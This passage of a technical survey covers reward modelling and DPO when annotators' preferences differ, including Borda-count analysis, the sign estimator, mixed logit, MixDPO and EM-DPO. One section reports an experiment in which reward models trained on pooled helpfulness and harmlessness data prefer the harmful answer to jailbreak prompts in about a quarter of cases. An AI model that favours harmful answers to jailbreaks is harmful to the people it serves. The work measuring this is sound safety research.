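| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

Raising the loss from 10 to 100 hardly changes the data, because people who already reject the answer nearly every time cannot reject it much more often. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use an example of this form to show that the harm from following the fitted score has no upper limit. The score stays positive as long as the mildly favorable group makes up more than 68.4 percent of the population, however large the minority's loss.

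The fitted model correctly predicts how many people choose each answer, but its score is a misleading target for training a policy. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training on the fitted score raises the policy's probability of giving the harmful answer from 50 to 62 percent. Training on average utility would reduce that probability to almost zero.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how this might happen to a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but deprives the others of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

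### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted score also depends on which answers annotators compare, as in Procaccia and colleagues' example of the copied answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate. Average win rate also decided the ranking in the copied-answer example.

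The proof is short if each answer has its own freely adjustable score and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Let z be an opponent drawn from the distribution that supplies answers for comparison. Changing the score r(y) of an answer y changes the loss at a rate proportional to

E_z[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] − E_z[ P(y beats z) ]

where E_z averages over opponents. The first term is the average win rate the model predicts for y, and the second is the actual average, its Borda count. At the minimum of the loss the difference is zero, so the two must be equal. The predicted win rate rises with r(y), and the curve relating the two is the same for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

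*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equality of predicted and actual win rates back to Zermelo's 1929 work. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, while the survey's version allows any distribution of opponents. That distribution can affect which answer wins. In the next example, 60 percent of people have one set of utilities, 40 percent have another, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Comparing an answer with itself again counts as half a win.

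| Answer | Utility to 60% | Utility to 40% | Average utility | Borda count, all answers equally common | Borda count, C only 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.567 | 0.555 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.633 | 0.505 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.230 |

When the three answers are equally common, the reward model ranks B first, even though A has the highest average utility and 60 percent of people prefer it to either of the others. B ranks first because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60 percent of the time. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers, the model ranks A first. A developer who filters out weak answers before annotators see them could therefore change which of the remaining answers scores highest.

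Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles across people. An answer's percentile for one person is the share of answers that person ranks below it, counting the answer itself as half. In the example, A's percentile is 5/6 for the larger group and 1/6 for the smaller, which averages to 0.567 across everyone. Percentiles don't measure how strongly people feel, so A's Borda count would be the same if the larger group valued it at 1,000, or if the smaller group valued it at −1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues are ambivalent about this, because ignoring the strength of preferences hurts the low-income students in their example, but they also think that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

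The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. According to the social choice survey, critics complain that the rule rewards blandness. The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who like A falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would drop from 0.633 to 0.433 and A would win.

DPO has the same problem. Rawat notes that it changes how developers represent the reward but provides no theory of whose preferences should count. Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and train only on the majority's verdict. According to the survey, this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote. Under that rule, A would come first in the example regardless of how often C appeared.

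Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, the Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Real tastes are unlikely to meet these requirements, since tastes for similar answers are correlated and people disagree more about jokes than about arithmetic.

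### An experiment with two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set from Anthropic, in which the source of disagreement is known, to test the effect of pooling. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the combined data receives no information about which instruction applied. The researchers then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

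| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. The researchers also trained models that estimate a spread of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. One of these models preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time when ranking answers by average utility, but only 13.4 percent when ranking by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of the spread. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. The experiment shows that pooling incompatible judgments can affect a reward model's behavior on prompts that matter for safety. It does not measure how much annotators' tastes differ,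 because the conflict came from the instructions.

### How the logit weights different people

The Borda theorem assumes each answer's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes scores from shared features, so it needs a separate analysis. The social choice survey describes a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

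Aouad and colleagues provide one for the case in which feature differences follow a normal distribution. Let x be the difference in features between two answers and b one person's weights, so that the person picks the first answer with probability σ(x·b). A logit fitted to everyone's choices has weights b̂ that satisfy

E[ σ(x·b̂) x ] = E[ σ(x·b) x ]

where the left side averages over pairs and the right side over pairs and people. For normally distributed x, a result known as Stein's lemma turns each side into a vector of weights multiplied by the average slope of the logistic curve. The covariance of the features appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

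b̂ ∝ E[ w(b) b ], with w(b) = average over pairs of p(1 − p)

where p is the person's probability of picking the first answer. The fitted weights are therefore a weighted average of people's own weights. A person who is torn between every pair gets a w of 0.25, while one who is 99 percent sure about every pair gets about 0.01. The method has older roots in statistics. According to *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016), Brillinger used Stein's lemma in 1982 to derive a closely related result for normally distributed predictors, and similar relations hold approximately for other distributions.

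People with stronger preferences have more pull on the logit's estimate, but only up to a limit, so Aouad and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the logit ends up ignoring the people who care most. A person's pull is the product of w and b, and someone with strong preferences has a small w but a large b. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, someone whose weights have a total length of 1 has a pull of 0.207. Multiplying those weights by 10 raises the pull to 0.393, and multiplying them by 100 raises it only to 0.399, slightly less than twice the original. Similarly, the minority's votes in the two-type example counted, but its influence stopped growing once its members were nearly certain.

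This uneven weighting can make the fitted reward differ from people's average preferences. Suppose half of annotators put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on humor, while the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on humor. The average weights are 1 and 0, so on average people are indifferent to humor. But the first group has stronger preferences overall and makes more predictable choices, so its w is 0.141, compared with 0.207 for the second group. The logit estimate of the weight on humor is therefore positive, at 23 percent of the weight on detail. More data would not correct this, and training the language model on this reward would make its responses more humorous.

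### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss so that it depends only on which answer wins. Their sign estimator looks for the reward that agrees with as many choices as possible. If *s* is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, each comparison contributes

loss = −sign(s)

which is −1 if the reward ranks the two answers as the annotator did and +1 if it reverses them. Manski's maximum score estimator has the same objective, though Aouad and colleagues do not cite it. Their contribution is to show what it recovers when tastes differ.

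The method requires tastes to be symmetric around the average, meaning that any deviation from the average utilities must be as common as the opposite deviation. Normally distributed tastes, which economists often assume, satisfy this condition. The two groups with opposite views on humor also satisfy it, because they deviate from the average by the same amount in opposite directions.

To see why symmetry helps, write t for the average utility gap between two answers and δ for one person's deviation from it. The share of people who pick the first answer is then

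g(t) = E[ σ(t + δ) ]

When t is zero, a person with deviation δ picks the first answer with probability σ(δ), and a person with deviation −δ picks it with probability 1 − σ(δ). These probabilities average to one half, and symmetry lets us pair everyone this way, so g(0) is one half. Raising t makes everyone more likely to pick the first answer, so a majority prefers it exactly when its average utility is higher. The argument requires deviations in the utility gap between the two answers to be symmetric, which is slightly stronger than requiring symmetry for each answer separately.

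A reward minimizes the sign loss if it ranks every pair as the majority does. Average utility does this when tastes are symmetric, and any other minimizer must then rank practically all pairs in the same order. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary enough, this order also determines the relative sizes of the average weights. In the humor example, the sign estimator would correctly put no weight on humor.

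Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the sign estimator's weights and the true average weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, the same slow rate as maximum score. They compare this with methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes without assuming its shape. The error of those methods shrinks roughly with the *d*-th root of the number of comparisons when there are *d* features. With 10 features, they would need about 1,000 times as much data to halve the error, compared with 8 times for the sign estimator.

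Minimizing the sign loss exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the loss has no slope for a training algorithm to follow. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace sign(s) with the smooth curve 2σ(λs) − 1 and adjust λ, which controls its steepness, during training. Using the ordinary logistic loss as the approximation would bring back the original problem, because that loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger, whereas the smooth sign loss levels off.

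### The test with digital twins

Researchers can't measure the error in an estimate of average utility without knowing the true average, which no set of human comparisons provides. Aouad and colleagues therefore simulated a population using 200 "digital twins", profiles based on real Americans' answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read a summary of each profile and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer one answer over the other, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a separate set of 2,880 weights to each twin and treated the average of these weights as the truth.

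With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the logit's weights were 63 degrees from the true average, while the sign estimator's were 41 degrees from it. The logit disagreed with average utility on about 12 percent of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8 percent. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between twins the most, the logit's disagreement rose to 18.2 percent and the sign estimator's to 11.2 percent. The simulation did not force tastes to be symmetric, so the sign estimator can tolerate some departure from its main assumption.

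Even the better estimate is far from the truth. If features varied equally in all directions, an angle of 41 degrees would mean disagreement on 23 percent of pairs. The actual figure was much lower, which suggests that most of the error concerns features on which the answers rarely differed. The twins were also fairly alike. On average, two twins' chances of preferring a given answer differed by 10 percentage points. One language model simulated all of them, and it may have understated how much real people disagree. A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that its method also predicts choices in human feedback better than the standard method does. However, human comparisons cannot confirm that the method recovers average utility.

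### When tastes are lopsided

The sign estimator does not solve the two-type example. The majority's utility is 3.3 above the average of −2.3 and the minority's is 7.7 below it, so tastes are not symmetric around the average. Since 51.2 percent of choices favor the answer, the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the logit does. With only one pair, both methods rank the more frequently chosen option higher. They differ only when a reward has to fit many pairs at once.

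In a symmetric population with the same average, half of people might gain 3.2 from the answer and half might lose 7.8. About 48 percent of choices would then favor it, and both methods would correctly reject it. Symmetry is sufficient for the sign estimator to rank answers correctly, but it isn't necessary. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, tastes are also lopsided, but the majority in each pair prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the sign estimator would rank the answers correctly, while the logit puts B first.

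A developer cannot check the assumption using anonymous comparisons of this pair, because they show only the share of people who chose each answer. If all annotators valued the answer at 0.05, about 51.2 percent of choices would also favor it, and preferring it would be right. The assumption is least plausible in cases like the Pell Grant, where the information matters a great deal to a minority of students and slightly annoys everyone else.

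## Mixed logit: estimating a distribution of tastes

When people's tastes differ, econometricians can estimate how the weights vary across the population instead of fitting one compromise set. Their standard tool is the mixed logit, which assumes that each person chooses according to an ordinary logit with their own weights. The analyst picks a family of distributions for the weights, such as the normal, and estimates the mean and spread from people's choices.

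### A logit averaged over people

Let b stand for one person's weights and xᵢ for the attributes of option i. If the analyst knew b, the choice probability would be the usual logit:

L(i | C, b) = exp(b·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b·xⱼ)

Since b is unknown, the analyst averages this probability over the distribution of weights in the population, f:

P(i | C) = ∫ L(i | C, b) · f(b | θ) db

The analyst estimates θ, the numbers that describe the distribution, such as its means, variances and correlations. The formula reduces to the conditional logit if everyone has the same weights, and to a latent class model if the weights can take only a few values.

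In this model, the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds for each person but not for the population. In the pony and bicycle example, suppose a bicycle's utility is zero and the pony's utility is a weight on animals that varies normally around zero. The pony then gets half of the choices against one bicycle, however widely tastes vary. Adding a second bicycle reduces the pony's share to a third if everyone's weight is zero, but only to 40 percent if the weights have a standard deviation of 2, and to 47 percent if it is 10. With a wide spread, most people strongly prefer either the pony or bicycles, so the second bicycle takes most of its share from the first. Unlike a nested logit, this model doesn't require the researcher to sort the options into groups, because the bicycles' shared attributes already make them similar.

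### From an unsolved integral to a theorem

In his 1976 survey, McFadden listed this integral among the field's unsolved problems. The economist Richard Quandt had studied consumers with random weights in the 1960s, but McFadden knew of no plausible distribution that made the integral easy to compute. Series approximations converged too slowly to be practical. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), McFadden and Train credit Boyd and Mellman (1980) and Cardell and Dunbar (1980) with introducing the mixed logit.

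McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions: utility must vary continuously with the attributes and with people's characteristics, the size of choice sets must have an upper limit, and ties must have zero probability. The proof approximates the true utility with a polynomial whose coefficients vary across people, then adds Gumbel noise, which turns each person's choice into a logit but is too small to change many choices. McFadden and Train note that other functions, including neural networks, could replace the polynomial.

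The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that an analyst can find it easily. It does not establish which distribution to use, how many terms the utility needs, or whether the data determine a unique distribution. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, the economist Denzil Fiebig and three colleagues complain that practitioners often misread the theorem as covering any mixed logit with normally distributed weights. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, add that the theorem does not hold if the analyst assumes that people's weights on different attributes are uncorrelated.

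Differences in taste can also be hard to detect. McFadden and Train devised a test for them and tried it on simulated samples of 1,000 choices among three options. In one experiment, half of people liked an attribute (a weight of 1.5) and the other half disliked it (−0.5). The test detected this difference in only 8.2 percent of samples, when 5 percent would be expected from false alarms alone. When half of people cared only about one attribute and half only about another, the test detected the difference in 39.8 percent of samples.

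### Estimation by simulation

Analysts usually replace the integral with an average over random draws. They start with a guess at the mean and spread of the weights and draw, say, 250 sets of weights from that distribution. For each observed choice, they calculate the logit probability under every draw and average the results. They then add up the logarithms of these averages:

simulated log-likelihood = Σₙ log( (1/R) · Σᵣ L(iₙ | Cₙ, bᵣ) )

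where n runs over the observed choices and r over the R draws. A computer adjusts the mean and spread until this sum stops rising. Throughout the search it reuses the same underlying random numbers, shifting and stretching them to match each new guess, because fresh numbers would make the sum jump around.

McFadden and Train illustrate the method with a survey in which 4,654 people each chose among six hypothetical vehicles, some of them electric or powered by natural gas. In the fitted model, the weight on vehicle size has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If these weights are normally distributed, about 42 percent of people prefer a smaller vehicle, other things being equal. An ordinary logit can show only that people on average prefer larger ones. McFadden and Train caution that spreads this large probably also reflect unobserved similarities between vehicles.

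When the data link several choices to one person, the analyst multiplies that person's choice probabilities before averaging:

Pₙ = ∫ L(i₁ | C₁, b) · L(i₂ | C₂, b) · … · L(i_T | C_T, b) · f(b | θ) db

Suppose half of annotators value a funny answer 2 units of utility more than a dry one, and the other half value it 2 units less. An annotator then picks the funny answer either 88 percent or 12 percent of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks the funny answer in both of two such comparisons is 40 percent, because people with lasting tastes tend to repeat their choices. Averaging the two rates before squaring would give 25 percent, which is the chance if a different randomly chosen annotator made each choice.

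Simulation also introduces a bias. The simulated probability is correct on average, but its logarithm averages too low, because underestimating a probability lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. Suppose an option's probability is 0.9 for half of people and 0.1 for the rest. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. The simulated logarithm averages −1.204 with one draw, −0.949 with two and −0.714 with 16. Collecting more choices does not reduce this bias, because every choice has the same error. According to McFadden and Train, the number of draws must grow faster than the square root of the number of observations, and analysts may need considerably more in practice. The error is largest when probabilities differ most between draws, so using too few draws can lead the analyst to underestimate how much tastes vary.

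### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, adapted the mixed logit to direct preference optimization. Write Δ for the chosen answer's log ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ). The penalty strength β, which is the same for every comparison, also determines how sharply the predicted choice responds to Δ. MixDPO treats this sensitivity as random and averages over its distribution:

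loss = −log E_β[ σ(βΔ) ]

Training adjusts the distribution of β along with the language model. In the lognormal version, β = exp(m + sε), where ε is a standard normal draw and training adjusts m and s. The loss averages over 16 draws per update. The gamma version needs no draws, because the average has a formula. When Δ is positive,

E_β[ σ(βΔ) ] = 1 − (λ/(λ + Δ))ᵏ + (λ/(λ + 2Δ))ᵏ − …

where k and λ set the shape and scale of the gamma distribution. The researchers use the first 1,000 terms. Compared with DPO, training takes about 2 percent longer with the lognormal version and 10 percent longer with the gamma version.

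Imai and colleagues describe the lognormal version's gradients as unbiased. They are unbiased for the 16-draw loss, but not for the loss with the exact average, because the logarithm of a 16-draw average is biased. The error is probably small. With their starting distribution, using 16 draws lowers the logarithm by only about 0.005 on average, even when Δ is −10.

The researchers trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment come from large, varied groups of annotators. Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness come from about 115 crowd workers, and the researchers treated them as the case with the least disagreement. GPT-4-Turbo judged each trained model's answers to 425 test prompts against the same model's answers before preference training. The paper reports two sets of results for the same settings.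 The table shows MixDPO's gain over DPO in each set, measured in percentage points of win rate.

| Data | Model | Lognormal, main results | Gamma, main results | Lognormal, appendix | Gamma, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | +8.5 | +11.2 | +2.3 | +5.3 |
| PRISM | Llama | +2.6 | +2.9 | −0.2 | +2.4 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | +5.3 | +11.8 | +5.3 | +9.0 |
| Community Alignment | Llama | +0.1 | −3.2 | +8.4 | 0.0 |
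| Anthropic | Pythia | +2.4 | −11.1 | −4.3 | −11.6 |
| Anthropic | Llama | +2.2 | −16.7 | +1.5 | −13.9 |

The abstract highlights the 11.2-point gain for Pythia on PRISM, where the win rate rose from 51.1 to 62.3 percent. In the appendix, DPO's win rate in that setting is 58.7 percent, which cuts the gain by more than half. The gamma version also did much worse than DPO on Anthropic's data in both sets of results. It is also unclear how much the lognormal version gains from learning the distribution. In the appendix, a fixed lognormal distribution had a win rate of 63.5 percent for Pythia on PRISM, compared with 61.0 percent for the learned one.

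Imai and colleagues also measured the margin between the log-probabilities each model gave to the answers annotators had chosen and those they had rejected. For Pythia on PRISM, both versions of MixDPO had larger margins than DPO across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment, and for all three types of conversation. Imai and colleagues conclude that MixDPO preserves subgroups' preferences better. But a model can increase its margins by moving further from the reference model in the same direction, without changing which answers it favors. The share of each group's choices that the model ranked correctly would be better evidence.

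### One direction for everyone

MixDPO cannot represent people who prefer opposite answers. Because β is always positive, βΔ has the same sign for everyone, so people in the model can differ only in how sure they are of the same ranking. In the earlier example of a mild majority and an intense minority, 51.2 percent of choices favored the harmful answer, so MixDPO would have to give that answer the higher reward, whatever the distribution of β. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

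With one anonymous judgment per pair, MixDPO is equivalent to DPO with a different link function, because the average of σ(βΔ) over β depends only on Δ, equals one half when Δ is zero, and increases with Δ. For example, β might be 0.5 for half of comparisons and 1.5 for the rest.

| Δ | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with mixed β |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
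| 4 | 0.982 | 0.939 |

Kallus's methods for an unknown link function already allow curves like this, and others that MixDPO cannot produce. A mixture of logistic curves with different positive sensitivities is always steepest at zero, so MixDPO could not fit the curves that Kallus made nearly flat in the middle.

The new curve also changes how much each comparison affects training. According to Imai and colleagues, MixDPO gives less weight to ambiguous or weakly held preferences. In this example, though, a comparison between two answers with equal log ratios has exactly the same effect as under DPO. Instead, comparisons that strongly contradict the model lose influence. At Δ = −4, a comparison has less than half the effect it would have under DPO. This helps if annotators clicked the wrong button, much as Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers did. But the choices of a minority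 with firm opposing views also strongly contradict the model, so they count for less too.

Imai and colleagues propose using the learned variance of β to measure how much a data set's annotators differ. They found that this variance fell faster on Anthropic's data than on the other two sets. But the variance depends on the overall size of β, which comparisons cannot determine, just as they cannot determine the scale of the noise. The mean of β also ended up lower on Anthropic's data. Dividing the standard deviation of β by its mean would remove this problem, but the ratio would still reflect anything that changes the shape of the link function, including careless labeling.

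### The dispute over scale and taste

Econometricians had already argued about a model with MixDPO's structure, the scale-only logit, in which people's weights differ only by a positive multiplier, called scale. Fiebig and colleagues compared it with the usual mixed logit, which has normally distributed weights, and with their own generalized logit, which lets both scale and tastes vary. They used ten data sets covering choices such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. By two common criteria that penalize extra parameters, the generalized logit did best on seven data sets and the scale-only logit on three, so a model with varying scale beat the usual mixed logit on all ten.

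Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these results do not show that scale varies. A mixed logit with correlated weights already allows all of a person's weights to be large or small together. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a lognormal scale produces a more flexible distribution, which may fit better for that reason alone.

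They demonstrated this with data from Denmark, where 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | −11,378.7 |
| Scale-only logit | −10,257.3 |
| Correlated normal weights | −9,654.0 |
| Correlated normal weights, with a separate scale | −9,347.3 |
| Correlated lognormal weights | −9,326.7 |
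| Correlated lognormal weights, with a separate scale | −9,323.9 |

Adding a separate scale greatly improves the fit when the weights are normal, which an analyst could take as proof that scale varies. It makes almost no difference when the weights are lognormal, because a lognormal weight times a lognormal scale is still lognormal.

The scale-only logit also fits far better than the ordinary logit here, even though the later rows show that it misses much of the variation in tastes. Hess and Train explain that its scale parameter absorbs whatever variation exists, so a better fit is not evidence that people differ only in scale. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, likewise found that allowing only scale to vary improved on the ordinary logit but did worse than models that allowed tastes to vary. The restriction can also distort the weights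 that everyone is assumed to share. In the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour's travel time was 37.91 kroner under the ordinary logit but 8.65 under the scale-only model. Similarly, a higher win rate for MixDPO does not show that annotators differ mainly in the strength of their preferences.

More information about each comparison could help separate scale from reward. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise scale vary by prompt and use annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer one answer. They turn each rating into a margin, a fixed number of reward units that the loss subtracts from the reward gap before dividing by the scale. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Margins of 1, 1 and 2 do not identify the scale, because they equal the differences between rewards of 2, 1 and 0,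 so changing the answers' rewards could have the same effect. Margins of 1, 1 and 1 do identify it, because no set of rewards has those differences. The theorem assumes that the model's comparison scores are already known. In practice most prompts have only one pair of answers, so the researchers fit a network that predicts the scale from the prompt, and they warn that the predicted scale may partly reflect the model's own errors. One version of their method won 68 and 65 percent of comparisons with DPO on two sets of prompts, but it also adjusts for answer length, so the result does not isolate the benefit of a varying scale.

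### Letting the direction vary

In a travel model, lognormal weights on time and cost make sense because nobody wants a slower or more expensive trip. People can still prefer different routes because the two weights vary separately from person to person. MixDPO instead applies a single positive multiplier to the whole reward, including qualities such as humor that some people like and others dislike.

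Several recent methods let the direction of preference vary continuously by giving each user weights on a shared set of reward functions. User u's score for an answer is

r_u = w_u1 · r₁ + w_u2 · r₂ + … + w_uK · r_K

If one function measures humor, users with weights of +1 and −1 on it will rank a funny and a dry answer in opposite orders. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this form with a logistic choice probability, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates the weights from a user's own choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a normal distribution instead of a point, then calculates the weights from how close that distribution is to each of several shared preference styles.

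These methods are meant to find the weights of individual users, whereas a mixed logit estimates how weights are distributed across the population. A developer could combine the two by assuming a distribution for the weights. For each user, the developer would multiply the probabilities of that user's choices and average the product over the distribution, as in the panel formula. The distribution could include people with opposite preferences.

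Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, object that analysts have to assume the shape of the population distribution, and that they usually use the average weights for a person whose choices they have never seen. They instead use machine learning to predict a person's weights from characteristics such as age and income, while keeping utility a weighted sum of the options' attributes.

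## Latent classes and personal reward models

A mixed logit requires the analyst to choose the shape of the taste distribution in advance. A latent class logit instead assumes that the population consists of a few types of people, called classes, each with its own weights. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which class, and estimates the classes' sizes and weights together. If π_q is the share of people in class q and b_q is that class's weights, the probability of one person's series of choices is

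P(i₁, …, i_T) = Σ_q π_q · L(i₁ | C₁, b_q) · … · L(i_T | C_T, b_q)

*A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (Kamakura and Russell, 1989) uses a latent class model to divide shoppers into segments that differ in brand preference and price sensitivity. It applies the model to competition between national brands and store brands.

### The expectation-maximization algorithm

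If the analyst knew everyone's class, fitting the model would only require a separate logit for each class. If the analyst knew each class's weights, Bayes' rule would give the probability that a person belongs to it:

P(class q | choices) = π_q · P(choices | b_q) / Σ_r π_r · P(choices | b_r)

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between computing each person's class probabilities and refitting each class's logit, weighting each person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that class. The new size of a class is the average probability of belonging to it across the whole sample.

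Suppose three annotators each choose ten times between a funny answer and a dry one. The analyst guesses two classes of equal size, one that picks the funny answer 60 percent of the time and one that picks it 40 percent of the time. Each funny pick then multiplies the odds that the annotator belongs to the first class by 1.5, and each dry pick divides them by 1.5.

| Annotator | Funny answers picked | Probability of first class, round 1 | Probability of first class, round 2 |
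|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.919 | 0.995 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.835 | 0.973 |
| C | 2 of 10 | 0.081 | 0.005 |

After the first round, the first class has a share of 0.612, the average of the three probabilities. Its rate of funny picks is

(0.919 × 8 + 0.835 × 7 + 0.081 × 2) / (10 × 1.835) = 0.728

The same calculation gives 0.312 for the second class. After another round the rates are 0.749 and 0.216, and the algorithm is close to its final answer, which puts A and B in one class and C in the other.

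Some versions assign each person entirely to the most likely class, as Aouad and colleagues did in a method they compared with their sign estimator. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead gives each user a small weight in the other classes, a compromise that makes the estimates for small groups more stable.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best. If both classes had started at 60 percent, the choices would have carried no information about membership, and both classes would have moved to the pooled rate of 57 percent and stayed there. *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Greene and Hensher, 2002) calls good starting values crucial, and analysts usually try several sets.

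### How many classes, and who is in them

Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so the likelihood alone can't settle how many to use. Analysts often choose the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log N − 2 × log-likelihood

Greene and Hensher studied 274 drivers in New Zealand, who each made 16 choices among hypothetical roads. They tried models with two to five classes and settled on three. Dividing each class's weight on being tailgated by its weight on cost gives the amount that class would pay to be tailgated for a smaller share of the trip.

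| Group | Share of drivers | Value of 10 percentage points less tailgating |
|---|---|---|
| First class | 32% | $0.62 |
| Second class | 27% | $4.16 |
| Third class | 41% | $0.16 |
| Ordinary logit | 100% | $0.82 |

A quarter of drivers care a great deal about tailgating, which the ordinary logit's figure doesn't show. The latent class model had a higher log-likelihood (−3,532.9) than the mixed logit (−3,594.6), but it used 23 parameters to the mixed logit's seven. BIC favors the latent class model if N is the number of drivers and the mixed logit if N is the number of choices, so the comparison is close.

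Class shares can also depend on personal characteristics. Greene and Hensher replace π_q with a second logit, in which a person's characteristics z determine the probability of each class:

π_q(z) = exp(z·θ_q) / Σ_r exp(z·θ_r)

This gives the analyst a starting estimate for someone who has made no choices. Once that person makes choices, the analyst updates the estimate using Bayes' rule.

### EM-DPO: one language model per class

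Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same algorithm to train a separate language model for each class. Under DPO, a language model's log ratios imply a probability for every choice an annotator made, so Bayes' rule gives class probabilities as before. The refitting step is ordinary DPO with weighted comparisons. If γ_nk is the probability that annotator n belongs to class k, the loss for that class's language model is

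loss_k = −Σ_n γ_nk · Σ_j log P_k(choice j of annotator n)

The published algorithm starts from identical copies of the reference model and equal class sizes, so in principle it would get stuck, as the two classes that both started at 60 percent did. Chidambaram and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by starting from groups found by k-means, a standard clustering method. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of classes.

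The first test of EM-DPO used simulated annotators who answered opinion poll questions as people in four countries do. The training set had 1,500 annotators, with 32 questions each, and the algorithm was not given their countries. The table shows how often the trained language models ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
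| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means groups, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO's average accuracy was only half a percentage point higher than that of a single model. It had a much larger advantage in reward margin, the scaled gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. For Pakistan, the margin was 1.62 with EM-DPO and 1.19 with a single model. As with MixDPO, though, a larger margin may only mean that training moved the language model further from the reference model. The test results also use whichever of EM-DPO's language models did best for each country, whereas a deployed system would have to work out which one a user needs.

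The second experiment used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated annotator made one choice. Choices between two options can fail to reveal such types, so Chidambaram and colleagues also tested choices among three. Weighted by the personalities' shares, accuracy was 60 percent with three options and 58 percent with two, the same as a single DPO model. Training on known personalities raised accuracy to about 74 percent.

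The experiments also show that the number of classes is hard to choose. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four for both data sets because reward margins either peaked at four or rose only slightly with more classes. But the second data set had three personalities, and accuracy showed no trend with the number of classes in either data set.

### Merging the policies by minimax regret

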